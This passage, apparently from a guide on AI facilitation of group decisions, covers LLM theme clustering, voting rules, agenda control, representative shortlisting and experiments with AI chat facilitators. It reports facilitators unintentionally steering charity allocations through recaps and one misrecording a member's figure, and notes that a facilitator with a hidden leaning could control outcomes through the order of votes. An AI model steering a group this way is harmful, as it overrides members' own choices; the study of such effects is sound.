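Tessler and colleagues point out that vote-based tools are limited in how they handle the content of what people write. These tools also can't group anything until people have voted. Language models can sort raw text before anyone votes. Each statement can be turned into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. An algorithm such as k-means then groups nearby statements, and a language model names each group. Alternatively, the model can read the statements, propose a list of themes and assign each statement to one or more of them. Talk to the City, from the AI Objectives Institute, and Sensemaker, from Jigsaw, both use language models to organise large collections of comments by topic.

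The six remarks from the board in the previous section show how much depends on the themes. One run might produce these:

| Theme | Remarks |
|---|---|
| The new site | The waiting list; the rent; "the site comes last for me"; backing the site once savings allow |
| Staff | Three nurses have resigned |
| Finances | Six weeks' running costs in the bank |

Another might produce these:

| Theme | Remarks |
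|---|---|
| Demand | The waiting list |
| Staffing | Three nurses have resigned; "the site comes last for me" |
| Money | The rent; six weeks' running costs in the bank; backing the site once savings allow |

Both groupings are sensible. But in the first, "the new site" is the largest theme, with four of the six remarks. A reader could mistake that for support, although one of the four puts the site last. A theme's size measures how much attention it got, so the facilitator should also show how many people in it are for and against.

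Many systems also set a minimum size for a theme and put the remaining remarks in "other". With a minimum of two remarks, the first run would put the resignations and the bank balance in "other" because each was mentioned only once. The list of themes would then omit the two strongest facts against opening the site now.

A theme such as "Money" can be too broad. It combines a claim that the charity can afford the rent with a warning that it might not be able to pay wages, and someone reading a summary of the theme might learn only that members discussed finances. A name like "Nurses are leaving over pay" states a claim that someone can check, whereas "Staffing concerns" conveys only a general worry. But a name that states a claim needs more care because it may not fit every remark in the group.

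An experiment by Polis's developers, reported in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), shows how far this blurring can go. It used Anthropic's Claude on a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The model sorted the residents' comments into topics and summarised them, then used its summaries to write new statements that residents might all accept. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) compared these with the residents' own most popular statements. Residents had voted 606 to 25 that the city's utility company should offer them internet service, and 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should abstain from voting on it. Claude's nearest equivalent to the first began "Technology is constantly changing", and none of its six statements mentioned conflicts of interest.

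The model was an early one, and nobody asked the residents whether they agreed with its statements. It also worked from a summary that listed topics such as traffic and media but left out what people had agreed about them. The developers reported that limits on how much text the model could process at once considerably affected the quality of the results. Newer models can process far more, but a facilitator that writes from theme names instead of the original statements will still lose this detail.

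A facilitator can measure how stable its themes are by rerunning the analysis with the statements shuffled, the prompt reworded or a different model, and checking which pairs of statements stay together. The board's six remarks form 15 pairs. The two runs above agree on seven of them, putting one pair in the same theme and keeping six pairs apart. Random groupings with themes of the same sizes would agree on about eight pairs, so these two runs agree no more than chance would produce. Low agreement means that the themes reflect a choice about how to divide the subject. It doesn't make either list wrong, but members should see that there was more than one way to divide it.

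### Whether computed consensus is consensus

Some people who have used Polis deny that it finds consensus. Connor reports that one of them, Rogier de la Rive Box, leads a civic association in a small Dutch city that stopped using Polis after one trial, partly over data protection. Polis had identified consensus, but de la Rive Box said "there were no substantive connections between the statements" and believes consensus comes only from discussion in person. Connor argues that Polis's developers treat consensus as a pattern already present in the votes that a computer can find, and that this can create an illusion of agreement.

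Part of this dispute is about what "common ground" means. Polis calls a statement common ground if different groups all tend to agree with it, even if it is unrelated to the other statements they agree on. Such statements can still be informative. In the Uber consultation, the two camps disagreed about whether Uber was regulated enough, but both wanted its drivers to have liability insurance.

But the objection is serious for a group that has to choose between options. All twelve board members might agree that the charity should open a new site, that it should raise pay and that it should build a reserve. Each statement would get the highest possible score, but the board would be no closer to deciding which proposal to fund. Small and colleagues accept that Polis does less well with questions about priorities.

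Agreement with a single statement is also easy to get. In Gelauff's data, about 82 percent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Vague statements are probably especially easy to agree with, since they give people little to object to.

The Computational Democracy Project didn't respond when Connor tried to contact it, but its pages suggest two replies. In its FAQ, the project accepts that a conversation could split evenly on every statement, but reports that this never seems to happen. That is weak evidence of common ground, because among a hundred statements, a few will nearly always win majority support. The better reply is in the project's *Polis*, which explains that organisers usually give the results, including divisive statements, to stakeholders or decision-makers to discuss together. Used this way, the software only identifies possible agreement,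 which people still have to test by talking.

This is close to what de la Rive Box wanted, and vTaiwan has done it. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how 104 people voted on Polis in December 2024 and 44 attended a workshop in Taipei a few days later. The moderators invited people from different opinion groups to explain their reasoning. A board could do the same with statement X by asking the supporters of staff pay what they would need before they could accept it. They might answer that the nurses' posts must be filled first, which the votes don't show.

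### What to check and show

A facilitator can group a board of twelve by members' stated first choices and list the reasons under each, without using an algorithm. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* likewise allows for groups defined by people's answers to a few hand-picked statements. These methods let everyone see why they are in a group.

In a larger consultation, the facilitator should wait until voting closes and then try several groupings, as Gelauff advises. These should include different numbers of groups, a version without the convenor's own statements, and at least one other method. K-means can leave some people far from the centre of their group, and Grossi points to newer algorithms designed to treat such people more fairly. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* also says there is no one "right way" to find groups. If a statement counts as common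 ground in every version, the facilitator can say so with some confidence. If it does so in only one, the facilitator should name that version and give the vote counts, because "eight of eight and one of four" is more informative to a board than "0.30".

The facilitator should also report how many participants are borderline, meaning their silhouette value is near zero or they change groups between versions. If a third of the participants are borderline, describing the whole group as two camps is misleading. Borderline participants may also be worth hearing from early in a meeting, because they share views with both sides. The facilitator shouldn't name them without permission, since in a small organisation a dot on a map may be enough to identify someone.

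Participants should have a say in the labels. The facilitator can privately show each person the proposed name of their group and the statements behind it, then ask whether the name describes them and what they would call the group instead. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that the AI judges it tested matched people's own ratings only weakly, so an AI judge is a poor substitute for asking them. If the members of a group labelled "opposed to growth" call themselves "staff first", the facilitator should use their name. If they can't agree on a name, they may not belong in one group. Similarly, the people who wrote the statements under a theme can say whether its heading fits. Anything left in "other" should appear in full, because readers can't tell from that label whether it contains trivial remarks or important news, such as the resignation of three nurses.

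## Ranking options and setting the order of discussion

The charity's board can know which camps exist, and why, and still not know which project to fund. As before, five of its twelve members rank the options site, pay, reserve; four rank them pay, reserve, site; and three rank them reserve, site, pay. Comparing the options two at a time gives these results.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| New site against staff pay | Site wins 8–4 |
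| Staff pay against reserve | Pay wins 9–3 |
| Reserve against new site | Reserve wins 7–5 |

The results form a cycle. Each member's ranking is consistent, but different members make up each majority, so whichever option the board chooses, most members would prefer another.

### How the order of votes picks the winner

Suppose the facilitator proposes a common committee procedure, in which the board votes on two options and the winner then faces the third.

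| First vote | Second vote | The board funds |
|---|---|---|
| Site beats pay | Reserve beats site | Reserve |
| Pay beats reserve | Site beats pay | Site |
| Reserve beats site | Pay beats reserve | Pay |

Whichever option is left out of the first vote wins the second. A facilitator who wanted to keep the money in reserve could suggest comparing the two spending proposals first and then asking whether the better one is worth more than saving the money, and few members would suspect that this order favored the reserve.

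In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a stronger result for options that vary by degrees, such as how much to spend on pay and how much on a building. If each voter prefers options closer to their own ideal, and no option beats all the others, some sequence of majority votes can lead from any option to any other, even one that nearly everyone dislikes.

On the board, this kind of control depends on the cycle. If two of the four supporters of staff pay ranked the site second instead of the reserve, the site would beat both rivals and win in any order. Whoever sets the order also needs to know the members' rankings. A human chair may have to guess them, but an AI facilitator that has just collected everyone's views already has them.

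The table's results also hold only if members don't look ahead. If they do, the winner changes under every order. For example, if the board votes on the site against pay first, the site's five supporters can work out that the site would win but then lose to the reserve, their last choice. If three of them vote for pay instead, pay wins 7–5 and then beats the reserve.

| First vote | Winner if members vote for the option they prefer | Winner if everyone looks ahead |
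|---|---|---|
| Site against pay | Reserve | Pay |
| Pay against reserve | Site | Reserve |
| Reserve against site | Pay | Site |

If members look ahead, a facilitator who knows this can still get any result by choosing a different order. With more options, looking ahead can give members some protection. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes theory in which an agenda setter has almost dictatorial power over voters who simply back what they prefer, and much less over strategic ones. But that theory covers only one type of agenda. When the article includes every type found in common parliamentary practice, the agenda has more influence, even over strategic voters.

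An AI facilitator can also write new proposals during the meeting. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model an agenda setter who adapts each proposal to the result of the previous votes. The setter gets their favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even though the voters think ahead and the setter can't commit to future proposals. The result requires a rich set of possible policies, such as the many ways to divide a budget, so it doesn't apply to a choice between three fixed projects. It would be relevant if the facilitator answered each vote with a new compromise, such as a smaller site with a modest pay rise. A facilitator shouldn't have a favourite outcome, but one with a hidden leaning would have the same opportunity as the setter.

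### The first question

Committees often settle a broad question before they compare individual options, and the agenda can then decide the result even without a cycle. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) describe a case from their own flying club, which was choosing its fleet of aircraft. Earlier meetings had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members had strong, conflicting opinions about those. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

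Plott and Levine then ran experiments on votes between sets of options, and concluded that the club's decision was not due to chance. They write that controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but that they don't know how wide the range is. An agenda can probably influence a choice between hundreds of fleets more than a choice between three projects.

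Three are enough, though. Suppose each board member votes for whichever side of a broad question includes their favourite.

| First question | Answer | Remaining vote | The board funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we spend the money or save it? | Spend, 9–3 | Site beats pay | Site |
| Should we open a new site? | No, 7–5 | Pay beats reserve | Pay |
| Should we raise pay? | No, 8–4 | Reserve beats site | Reserve |

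All three questions sound neutral. If asked "Should we open a new site?", the board would say no even if the site could beat each of its two rivals in a head-to-head vote, because seven members have a different favourite.

People answer broad questions differently. If members voted to avoid their last choice instead, they would approve the site 8–4 at the same question. Plott and Levine's theory allows for such differences by giving each voter some probability of using each of several decision rules. A facilitator therefore can't be certain of the result, but it can't assume that a broad opening question is harmless.

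### One ballot, several winners

If everyone ranks all three options on a single ballot, the order of voting can't affect the result, but the board has to choose how to count the rankings.

| Counting rule | Site | Pay | Reserve | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 5 | 4 | 3 | Site |
| Borda count (2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second) | 13 | 13 | 10 | Site and pay tie |
| Runoff between the two options with the most first choices | 8 | 4 | – | Site |
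| Approval, if members approve their top two | 8 | 9 | 7 | Pay |

Counting only first choices leaves out what the other members think of the winner, while the Borda count and approval voting favour options that many members find acceptable. Pay does well under both because only three members ranked it last.

The Schulze method uses pairwise comparisons to find chains of wins from one option to another, and measures each chain by its weakest win. The site beats pay with 8 votes and pay beats the reserve with 9, so the chain from the site to the reserve has a strength of 8. The reserve beats the site with only 7, so the site ranks above the reserve. The site also ranks above pay, by 8 to 7, and wins overall. Tessler and colleagues explain that the Habermas Machine can use this method in its simulated vote on draft statements.

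The site therefore has the strongest claim under these rules. The reserve wins under none of them, but it could win if the board voted in a particular order, which is a good reason to prefer a single ballot to a series of votes. Even so, the site isn't the board's clear preference, since seven of the twelve members would rather have the reserve.

### Near-duplicate options

An AI facilitator can easily list ten options when members had only three in mind, and some will be nearly the same. Suppose it lists "rent a new site" and "buy a new site" separately, and the site's five supporters split 3–2 between them. If the board counts first choices, staff pay now wins with four votes, although nobody has changed their mind about pay.

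Under the Borda count, a near-duplicate can instead help the option it resembles. Suppose someone who supports a staff pay rise adds "raise pay, but three months later", and everyone ranks it just below the original. With four options, a first choice earns 3 points, a second 2 and a third 1.

| Option | Borda points before | Borda points after |
|---|---|---|
| New site | 13 | 21 |
| Staff pay | 13 | 25 |
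| Staff pay, three months later | – | 13 |
| Reserve | 10 | 13 |

Pay now wins clearly instead of tying, because the weaker version of it pushes the site further down some ballots while ranking below the original pay option. The Schulze method resists both effects. In a 2003 article cited in *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), Schulze calls the method "clone-independent", meaning that adding near-copies of an option shouldn't change whether that option or a rival wins.

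Merging options can erase differences that matter to the group. A language model may classify renting and buying as duplicates when the difference matters a great deal to a treasurer. The facilitator can point out possible duplicates and ask the members who proposed them whether they would accept a single entry. The board should settle the list before anyone votes.

### Exaggeration

Members can also gain influence by misreporting their preferences. Under the Borda count, the site and pay tie at 13 points. If one supporter of the site falsely ranks pay last instead of second, pay drops to 12 and the site wins. The site also wins if two supporters do this. If three do, the site ties with the reserve, and if all five do, the reserve, their actual last choice, wins with 15 points.

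Members can gain more by exaggerating when ratings are added up. A member who honestly rates the site 6 out of 10 and pay 5 gives the site a one-point lead, but can raise that to ten points by reporting 10 and 0. That is as much as ten honest colleagues with the same mild preference would add together. Tessler and colleagues warn of this weakness and question whether the strength of different people's feelings can be compared directly. Averaging ratings has the same problem. In Gudiño-Rosero's experiment with software agents representing lawmakers, an AI mediator writes several candidate statements and keeps the one with the highest average rating. That is reasonable for agents that rate honestly, but risky for a board whose members know how the system works.

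Rankings limit the damage because each member can put only one option first, but they discard differences in how strongly members prefer an option. A member who thinks the charity will run out of money without a reserve counts the same as one who slightly prefers having one. It is better for the first member to explain the danger to the others, who can check it against the accounts, than to express it only as a number on a private form.

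### Shortlisting and the bloc of three

When a group doesn't have time to discuss every proposal, the facilitator has to choose which ones it will discuss. Suppose the board has five proposals and time for three. Five members each approve all three versions of the site proposal (rent, buy or share a building), four others approve the one pay proposal, and the remaining three approve the one reserve proposal. If the facilitator shortlists the three proposals with the most approvals, all three will be versions of the site proposal, and seven members will have nothing they support on the shortlist.

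Justified representation is a rule meant to prevent this. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) applies it to online comments. For $n$ members and a shortlist of $k$ places, the rule covers any group of at least $n/k$ members who all approve some option in common, the same threshold as in proportionally representative clustering. At least one member of each such group must approve something on the shortlist. With three places, the rule covers any four board members who approve a common option, so staff pay must get a place.

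The three reserve supporters again fall short, so a shortlist of renting a site, buying a site and raising pay satisfies the rule and leaves them out. A fourth supporter may not help. If one of the site's supporters also approves the reserve, the rule treats all four as represented because that member approves the site too.

A fourth place would protect them, but the facilitator can also keep the shortlist at three by counting, for each place, only the approvals of members who don't yet have an approved option on the list. A version of the site then gets the first place with five approvals, pay gets the second with four, and the reserve gets the third with three, so every member has approved something on the list. Revel and colleagues use a similar procedure but stop once they have satisfied the rule, then fill the remaining places with the highest-scoring comments. In the board's case, that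 would give the last place to another version of the site.

Even this minimal guarantee made a clear difference in the researchers' tests. They used data from Remesh, a platform where participants write opinions and vote on some of the others, and chose eight comments for each of ten questions about campus protests. When they chose the comments with the most approvals, 18 percent of participants approved of none of them. Requiring justified representation cut that share to 5 percent and reduced total approvals by only about 5 percent. Remesh's software had predicted most of the approvals, because each participant had voted on only a few comments. The researchers also reranked old comments instead of running a new discussion.

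*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* compares more methods on data from the same platform. On the two most divisive questions, choosing the most popular opinions represented participants no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse, because the popular opinions resembled one another. Methods based on justified representation did best when the shortlist was very short. No method did best on every measure. Choosing opinions to cover the widest range of views produced less repetition but did not guarantee representation to any group, however large.

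### Letting a model write the shortlist

A facilitator can also consider statements that no member wrote. In generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues introduced, a language model drafts new statements for groups of people and uses what each person has already said to predict how they would rate a draft. A voting procedure decides which statements to keep.

With 100 participants and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The system looks for the draft whose 20th-highest predicted rating is highest, keeps it, and sets aside the 20 people predicted to like it most. It then repeats the process with the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model found drafts and predicted ratings perfectly, the result would satisfy balanced justified representation. Their version of this rule requires each statement to represent an equal share of participants. It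 also guarantees that no group of at least 20 people would all rate their assigned statements below some level while all rating some other statement at or above it.

A shortlist of three would assign four board members to each statement. After the system has assigned four supporters to the site and four to pay, one site supporter and the three reserve supporters remain. A model might write the compromise "Open the site once we have three months' costs saved", which one reserve supporter has already said they would back. This would put the reserve supporters' main concern on the shortlist. But if the other two reserve supporters don't want a new site at all, the shortlist still leaves out their view, so the facilitator should ask them before using the compromise.

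A later version of the paper reports an August 2024 trial on abortion policy. The system, which used GPT-4o, wrote five statements from the views of 100 US residents, and a new sample of 100 rated them. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote five statements from a single prompt containing everyone's answers.

| | Generative social choice | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
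| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Average rating (0 to 6) | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Largest group with a shared objection | 5 | 9 |

The last row gives the number of people who all rated the same statement on the other list at or above a given level and their own assigned statement below it. The guarantee fails only if there are at least 20 such people, so neither list clearly failed. The single prompt did nearly as well, which suggests that most of the success came from the model and the choice of five distinct positions. The researchers also matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, choosing the matches that gave the highest average rating. The scores therefore show that nearly everyone could find a statement close to their own view, but not that people thought the list as a whole was fair.

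Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the same main title, asked what happens when the model makes mistakes. Suppose the model's drafts attract only a share $\gamma$ of the support that the best possible statement would get, but its other judgements are exact. The guarantee then covers only groups of at least

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{n}{k}.$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.75, the threshold for the board's three-place shortlist rises from 4 to 5.33, so a group would need six members to be guaranteed a place. The four supporters of staff pay would lose their guarantee because of the model's poor drafting. Errors in the model's predicted ratings weaken the guarantee further, and in the original trial those ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale.

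Boehmer and colleagues also built a system called PROSE, which divides a fixed number of words among statements without fixing the number of statements. They tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from the Polis consultation in Bowling Green. PROSE had the highest average score on all four datasets, and its lead was statistically significant in 14 of 16 comparisons with simpler methods. In Bowling Green it averaged 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, against 3.06 for the best alternative. But GPT-4o wrote PROSE's statements and, with a different prompt, also gave the scores, and nobody asked the reviewers or residents for their ratings. The results are encouraging about the procedure but weak evidence that people would feel better represented.

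Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard for important decisions that they call "trust, but verify". Participants vote on the model's statements and on statements written by other participants. The group adopts the model's list only if no participant's statement reveals a subgroup that the list wrongly leaves out. A board of twelve could do this in a few minutes, and its members' actual votes would replace the model's predictions.

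### Position in a list

The order in which a ballot lists the options can influence how members vote, and so affect the result even under a good counting rule. In elections, candidates listed first tend to gain a small advantage. Language models can also favour an answer because of where it appears. The size of this effect varies with the model and the task, so a convenor should measure it on the ranking the facilitator will produce.

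*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that input order had no meaningful effect on summaries. Rankings are more vulnerable to order effects because they have to put one option first, while a summary can include several views. On the board, the Borda tie would become 14 to 12 if a single member swapped the site and pay because of where those options appeared on the ballot.

Three options have six possible orders, so the facilitator can give each order to two of the twelve members. Each option then comes first on four ballots. Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible orders, but ten versions of the list are enough to put each option in each position once. The facilitator can make each new version by moving the top item of the previous one to the bottom.

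The facilitator can test a model in the same way, by asking it to rank the three options in all six orders with neutral labels. It should look at each result as well as the average, because a model that always picked the first option would choose each one twice, and the average would look like a balanced judgement. If the winner changes with the order, the facilitator shouldn't present a ranking. A single random order, like the one used for the input to Gudiño-Rosero's mediator, stops anyone from choosing a favourable order but doesn't remove the order's effect on the ranking.

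When members have submitted rankings, the facilitator can count them with ordinary software rather than a language model, and any member can check the arithmetic. If the model infers rankings from what people said in discussion, each member should confirm their own before it counts.

### A procedure for the board

The board should agree on the list of options, how members can add to it, and the counting and tie-break rules before the facilitator collects any views. A single ranked ballot counted by the Schulze method is a reasonable choice for this board, because near-duplicate options have little effect on the result and nobody has to set an order of votes. A runoff is easier to explain, which may matter more to some groups.

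The board should also choose the criteria for comparing the options. The site scores best on how many people leave the waiting list, pay on how many nurses stay, and the reserve on how long the charity could survive a late grant. Members can propose criteria privately and then agree on their weights before the facilitator fills in any scores. They will probably propose criteria that suit their favourites, but the others can at least see and dispute them.

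The facilitator can draw the order of discussion by lot and give each option equal time, so that the last one doesn't get only the final five minutes. If a member thinks of a compromise, the board can add it before the ballot and give people time to consider it. The facilitator shouldn't introduce a compromise of its own between votes.

After the ballot, the facilitator should report the result under the agreed rule and show what the results would have been under other rules. Showing the other results may encourage the losing side to argue for a different rule, so the board needs to name the binding rule before the vote. The report could read as follows.

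> Under the rule you agreed on, the new site wins. It would also win if you counted only first choices or held a runoff. It would tie with staff pay on Borda points, and staff pay would win if each of you approved your top two. Seven of you prefer the reserve to the new site. Before you confirm the decision, would you like to discuss what those seven would need in order to support the site?

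## Guiding a live discussion

Once the seven members who prefer the reserve start explaining what they would need, the facilitator has to decide after every remark whether to speak. If it speaks, it then chooses whether to address the whole board or one person, and whether to recap, ask a question, invite a quiet member to contribute, or argue against the leading option.

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI systems as discussion facilitators with nearly 5,000 people, mostly strangers typing in short online chats. The systems often changed how groups talked, but there is less evidence that they improved decisions. One pair of experiments suggests that a facilitator can change what a group decides without making its members more likely to agree.

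### Speaking only when there is a reason

Researchers often study group decisions with a hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds privately. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, the November 2026 experiment with 414 participants, used a hidden profile in which 138 groups of three chose between three candidates for a professorship. The candidates were rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. Everyone saw four of the attributes, and each member saw two more that the others did not.

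The members knew that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four and the others had three each, but each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate. After at least five minutes of chat, the members voted separately. They earned a bonus only if all three chose A.

A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had one that wrote to the whole group, and a third had a private one for each member. Software checked the chat every 10 seconds. When it found a new message, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 by how much each would help at that moment.

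| Intervention | What raises its score | What lowers its score |
|---|---|---|
| Recap | Members discuss several attributes at once, repeat themselves or ask what they have covered | A recap in the last few messages |
| Invitation to a quiet member | Someone has said nothing for 8 to 10 messages or has named no specific attribute | Everyone has contributed recently |
| Arguing the other side | Members agree quickly and nobody objects | Members already disagree, or nobody has proposed a candidate |

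If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote that intervention in fewer than 75 words. If someone posted in the meantime, the system discarded the draft and scored the conversation again. The model's instructions described 60 to 70 as a moderate need and 80 to 100 as a strong one, so the facilitator spoke only when the model rated the need as more than moderate. The researchers checked the threshold on pilot conversations but didn't compare it with other thresholds, so 70 may not be right for another group.

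| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that all voted for A | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Groups that all voted for the same candidate | 23 of 46 | 37 of 46 | 38 of 46 |
| Private facts about A that members shared | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Messages agreeing with a choice, compared with no facilitator | – | +57% | +59% |

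Either kind of facilitator multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.69, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 6.28. This is a large improvement, although its exact size is uncertain.

The first row counts a group as correct only if it was unanimous, so it should be read with the second row, which follows from the odds ratios in the paper. Unanimous groups chose A 65 percent of the time without a facilitator and about 70 percent with one, so most of the gain came from more groups agreeing. The number of groups that agreed on a wrong candidate also rose, from 8 to 11 with private facilitators and 12 with a shared one. The additional unanimous groups still chose A more often than the one-third expected by chance. But a board that can decide by majority has less to gain from a facilitator that mainly turns split votes into unanimous ones.

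Only the shared facilitator led members to reveal significantly more private facts about A. Luck probably also contributed to some of the correct decisions. In 11 of the facilitated groups, no member had seen facts that clearly favoured A, but six of those groups chose A unanimously.

The facilitator didn't know the candidates' ratings or the right answer, but the shared facilitator's instructions listed which member had information about which attributes, so it could ask the right person about teaching. A board's facilitator wouldn't normally know which member has spoken to the landlord or which has read the nurses' resignation letters.

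### Why more facts did not help in an earlier experiment

*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, a 2025 study, found that an AI facilitator got members to share more facts without improving their decisions. Its 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each group had either no facilitator, a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or an AI facilitator (GPT-4o) that posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

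Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts than groups with no facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the groups with the AI facilitator, compared with 39 percent of those without one. But 23 percent of the groups with the AI facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31 percent of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

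It is tempting to credit the better result in the hiring experiment to better timing, but the two experiments differed in many other ways.

| | City experiment | Hiring experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own facts | All favoured the same wrong city | Each favoured a different candidate |
| Finding the best option | Judge how much each fact matters | Count exceptional ratings |
| Pay | The same whatever the group chose | A bonus if everyone chose correctly |
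| Facilitator's timing | Every 90 seconds | When a score passed 70 |
| Arguing the other side | No | Yes |
| A correct decision | Most members chose the best city | All members chose the best candidate |

The first two differences seem at least as important as timing. If the groups in the city experiment had added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63 percent of those with the AI facilitator would have chosen the best city. But members didn't weigh the facts that way. Their choices were linked much more strongly to what they said about the city they had all favoured at the start than to what they said about the best one. In the hiring experiment, members arrived with three different favourites, so they had to compare what they knew.

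The hiring facilitator's recaps also listed how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far. The candidate with the most was the right answer, so a recap nearly gave the group the result. A board can't use a tally like this to decide whether 25 places at a new site matter more than keeping its nurses.

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the timing while keeping the task the same. Until someone does, a convenor can expect an AI facilitator to bring out more facts, but should be less confident that the group will use them well.

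### Automated and human facilitators

The city experiment also compared AI facilitators with human ones. Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned about 2.5 more facts than groups with a human one, and groups with a human facilitator did not mention significantly more facts than groups with none. But the human facilitators were ordinary participants with a few instructions, so we can infer little about how the AI would compare with a professional.

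The human facilitators averaged nine messages of nine words each, while the AI averaged seven messages of 79 words. The AI addressed a particular member in 68 percent of its messages and the humans in 25 percent, perhaps because people feel awkward calling on strangers. Members rated the AI better at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting. Some said it rushed them or interrupted the flow.

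Neither kind of facilitator improved the final decision. The results for human facilitators also mean that a board can't expect much from asking an untrained member to keep the discussion moving.

### When to stay silent

A long message can distract the group because it can push several members' remarks off the screen. In the charity experiments described below, Google's Gemini, when given little instruction beyond helping the group agree, wrote more than 80 percent of the words in the discussions it facilitated. People still preferred it to a briefer model, Claude Haiku, so popularity is a poor guide to how much a facilitator should say.

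*Learning to GUIDE the Group* tried to find better rules for timing. Its system studied facilitated conversations and what participants said about them, then wrote and revised a list of rules. An AI judge that the researchers had checked against human raters compared each version with the previous one. Several of the 53 rules in the final list concern silence. The facilitator should hold back while members are exchanging messages quickly, let someone answer when another member has asked them a question, and wait longer after a controversial claim. It also shouldn't reopen an agreement the group has already made.

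The researchers then used these rules in 462 live conversations and compared the results with 432 earlier conversations in which the facilitator followed instructions written by experts. The new facilitator spoke about 25 percent less often. Members' ratings of friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, and members felt slightly more comfortable speaking.

The share of groups that reached agreement on a charity fell from 88 to 84 percent, and the share that agreed on a valid way to divide money in a negotiation fell from 85 to 77 percent. Neither drop was statistically significant, but they are reasons not to assume that silence is harmless. The comparison also wasn't randomised. The second set of participants came later and expected less of AI facilitators from the start, which may explain some of the difference.

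### Recaps that become anchors

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* gives a reason to doubt that a recap is the safest thing a facilitator can do, even though a recap adds nothing new. The paper, published in 2026, reports two experiments in which a total of 879 participants, in groups of three, helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, a group had five minutes to discuss three of the charities, and then each member entered a final division of the money. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the actual donations.

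The first experiment compared three AI models. The second, with 675 people, compared two versions of Gemini with no facilitator. One version mostly summarised, while the other looked for problems such as uneven participation or hasty agreement and usually responded with a question.

Neither the summarising facilitator nor the questioning one increased agreement significantly more than unfacilitated discussion did. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by about 29 points without a facilitator, 32 with the summarising one and 26 with the questioning one. There was little room for improvement, since at least half of the unfacilitated discussions ended in complete agreement.

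The groups' decisions did change, at least for some charities. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one, although nobody had told either facilitator to disfavour it.

The researchers suggest this happened through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. Members mention many possible splits in passing, but when a facilitator repeats an unusual one in a summary, it can start to look like a serious proposal.

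One transcript from the first experiment shows how this might work. One member had given two animal charities 40 percent each and an orphans' charity 20. Another had split everything between the animal charities but added, "I can definitely change". The facilitator restated both divisions, and the first member then offered to move to 50–50. The facilitator put 50–50–0 to the group, leaving nothing for the orphans' charity, and asked members to confirm it until all three had. These members liked animals, so they might have chosen this split anyway, but the facilitator had helped turn a tentative suggestion into the only option under consideration.

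In another transcript, the facilitator kept averaging the members' latest figures, and when one member accepted an average, it treated that average as the member's own position in the next round. Another member asked for "40-40-20" and then explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but the facilitator used 40. Nobody corrected the error before time ran out. With the right figures, the facilitator's last proposal would have given seven points less to the rainforest and seven more to humanitarian aid in Sudan.

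The case for anchoring is incomplete. If recaps were the main cause, the summarising facilitator should have shifted the allocations to the Global Fund for Women more than the questioning one, but it shifted them less. The questioning facilitator often checked whether the group really agreed, which may also have drawn attention to particular splits. An experiment could test for anchoring by having some facilitators repeat members' figures and others repeat only their reasons.

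The shifts also need to be replicated. The researchers hadn't designed the experiments to test for steering, so the analysis was exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 chances to find a difference. Both results survived a standard correction for multiple comparisons, but members of a group influence each other, so a test that counts each person separately would overstate the certainty. Each group discussed the Global Fund for Women only once, which leaves roughly 75 discussions of it in each condition. There was also no human facilitator for comparison, so nobody knows whether a person giving recaps would have caused a similar shift.

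For the charity's board, the risk is greatest when members start naming figures. Suppose they are discussing how much to save before opening the site. One supporter of a reserve has suggested three months' costs, and another says, half seriously, "or twelve". If the facilitator then says that "proposals range from three to twelve months", seven or eight months sounds moderate, although nobody proposed it. The facilitator should ask each of the twelve members for a figure privately and then show all the figures together. If ten members say three or four months, the board can see that twelve months is unusual.

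### Feeling included and being included

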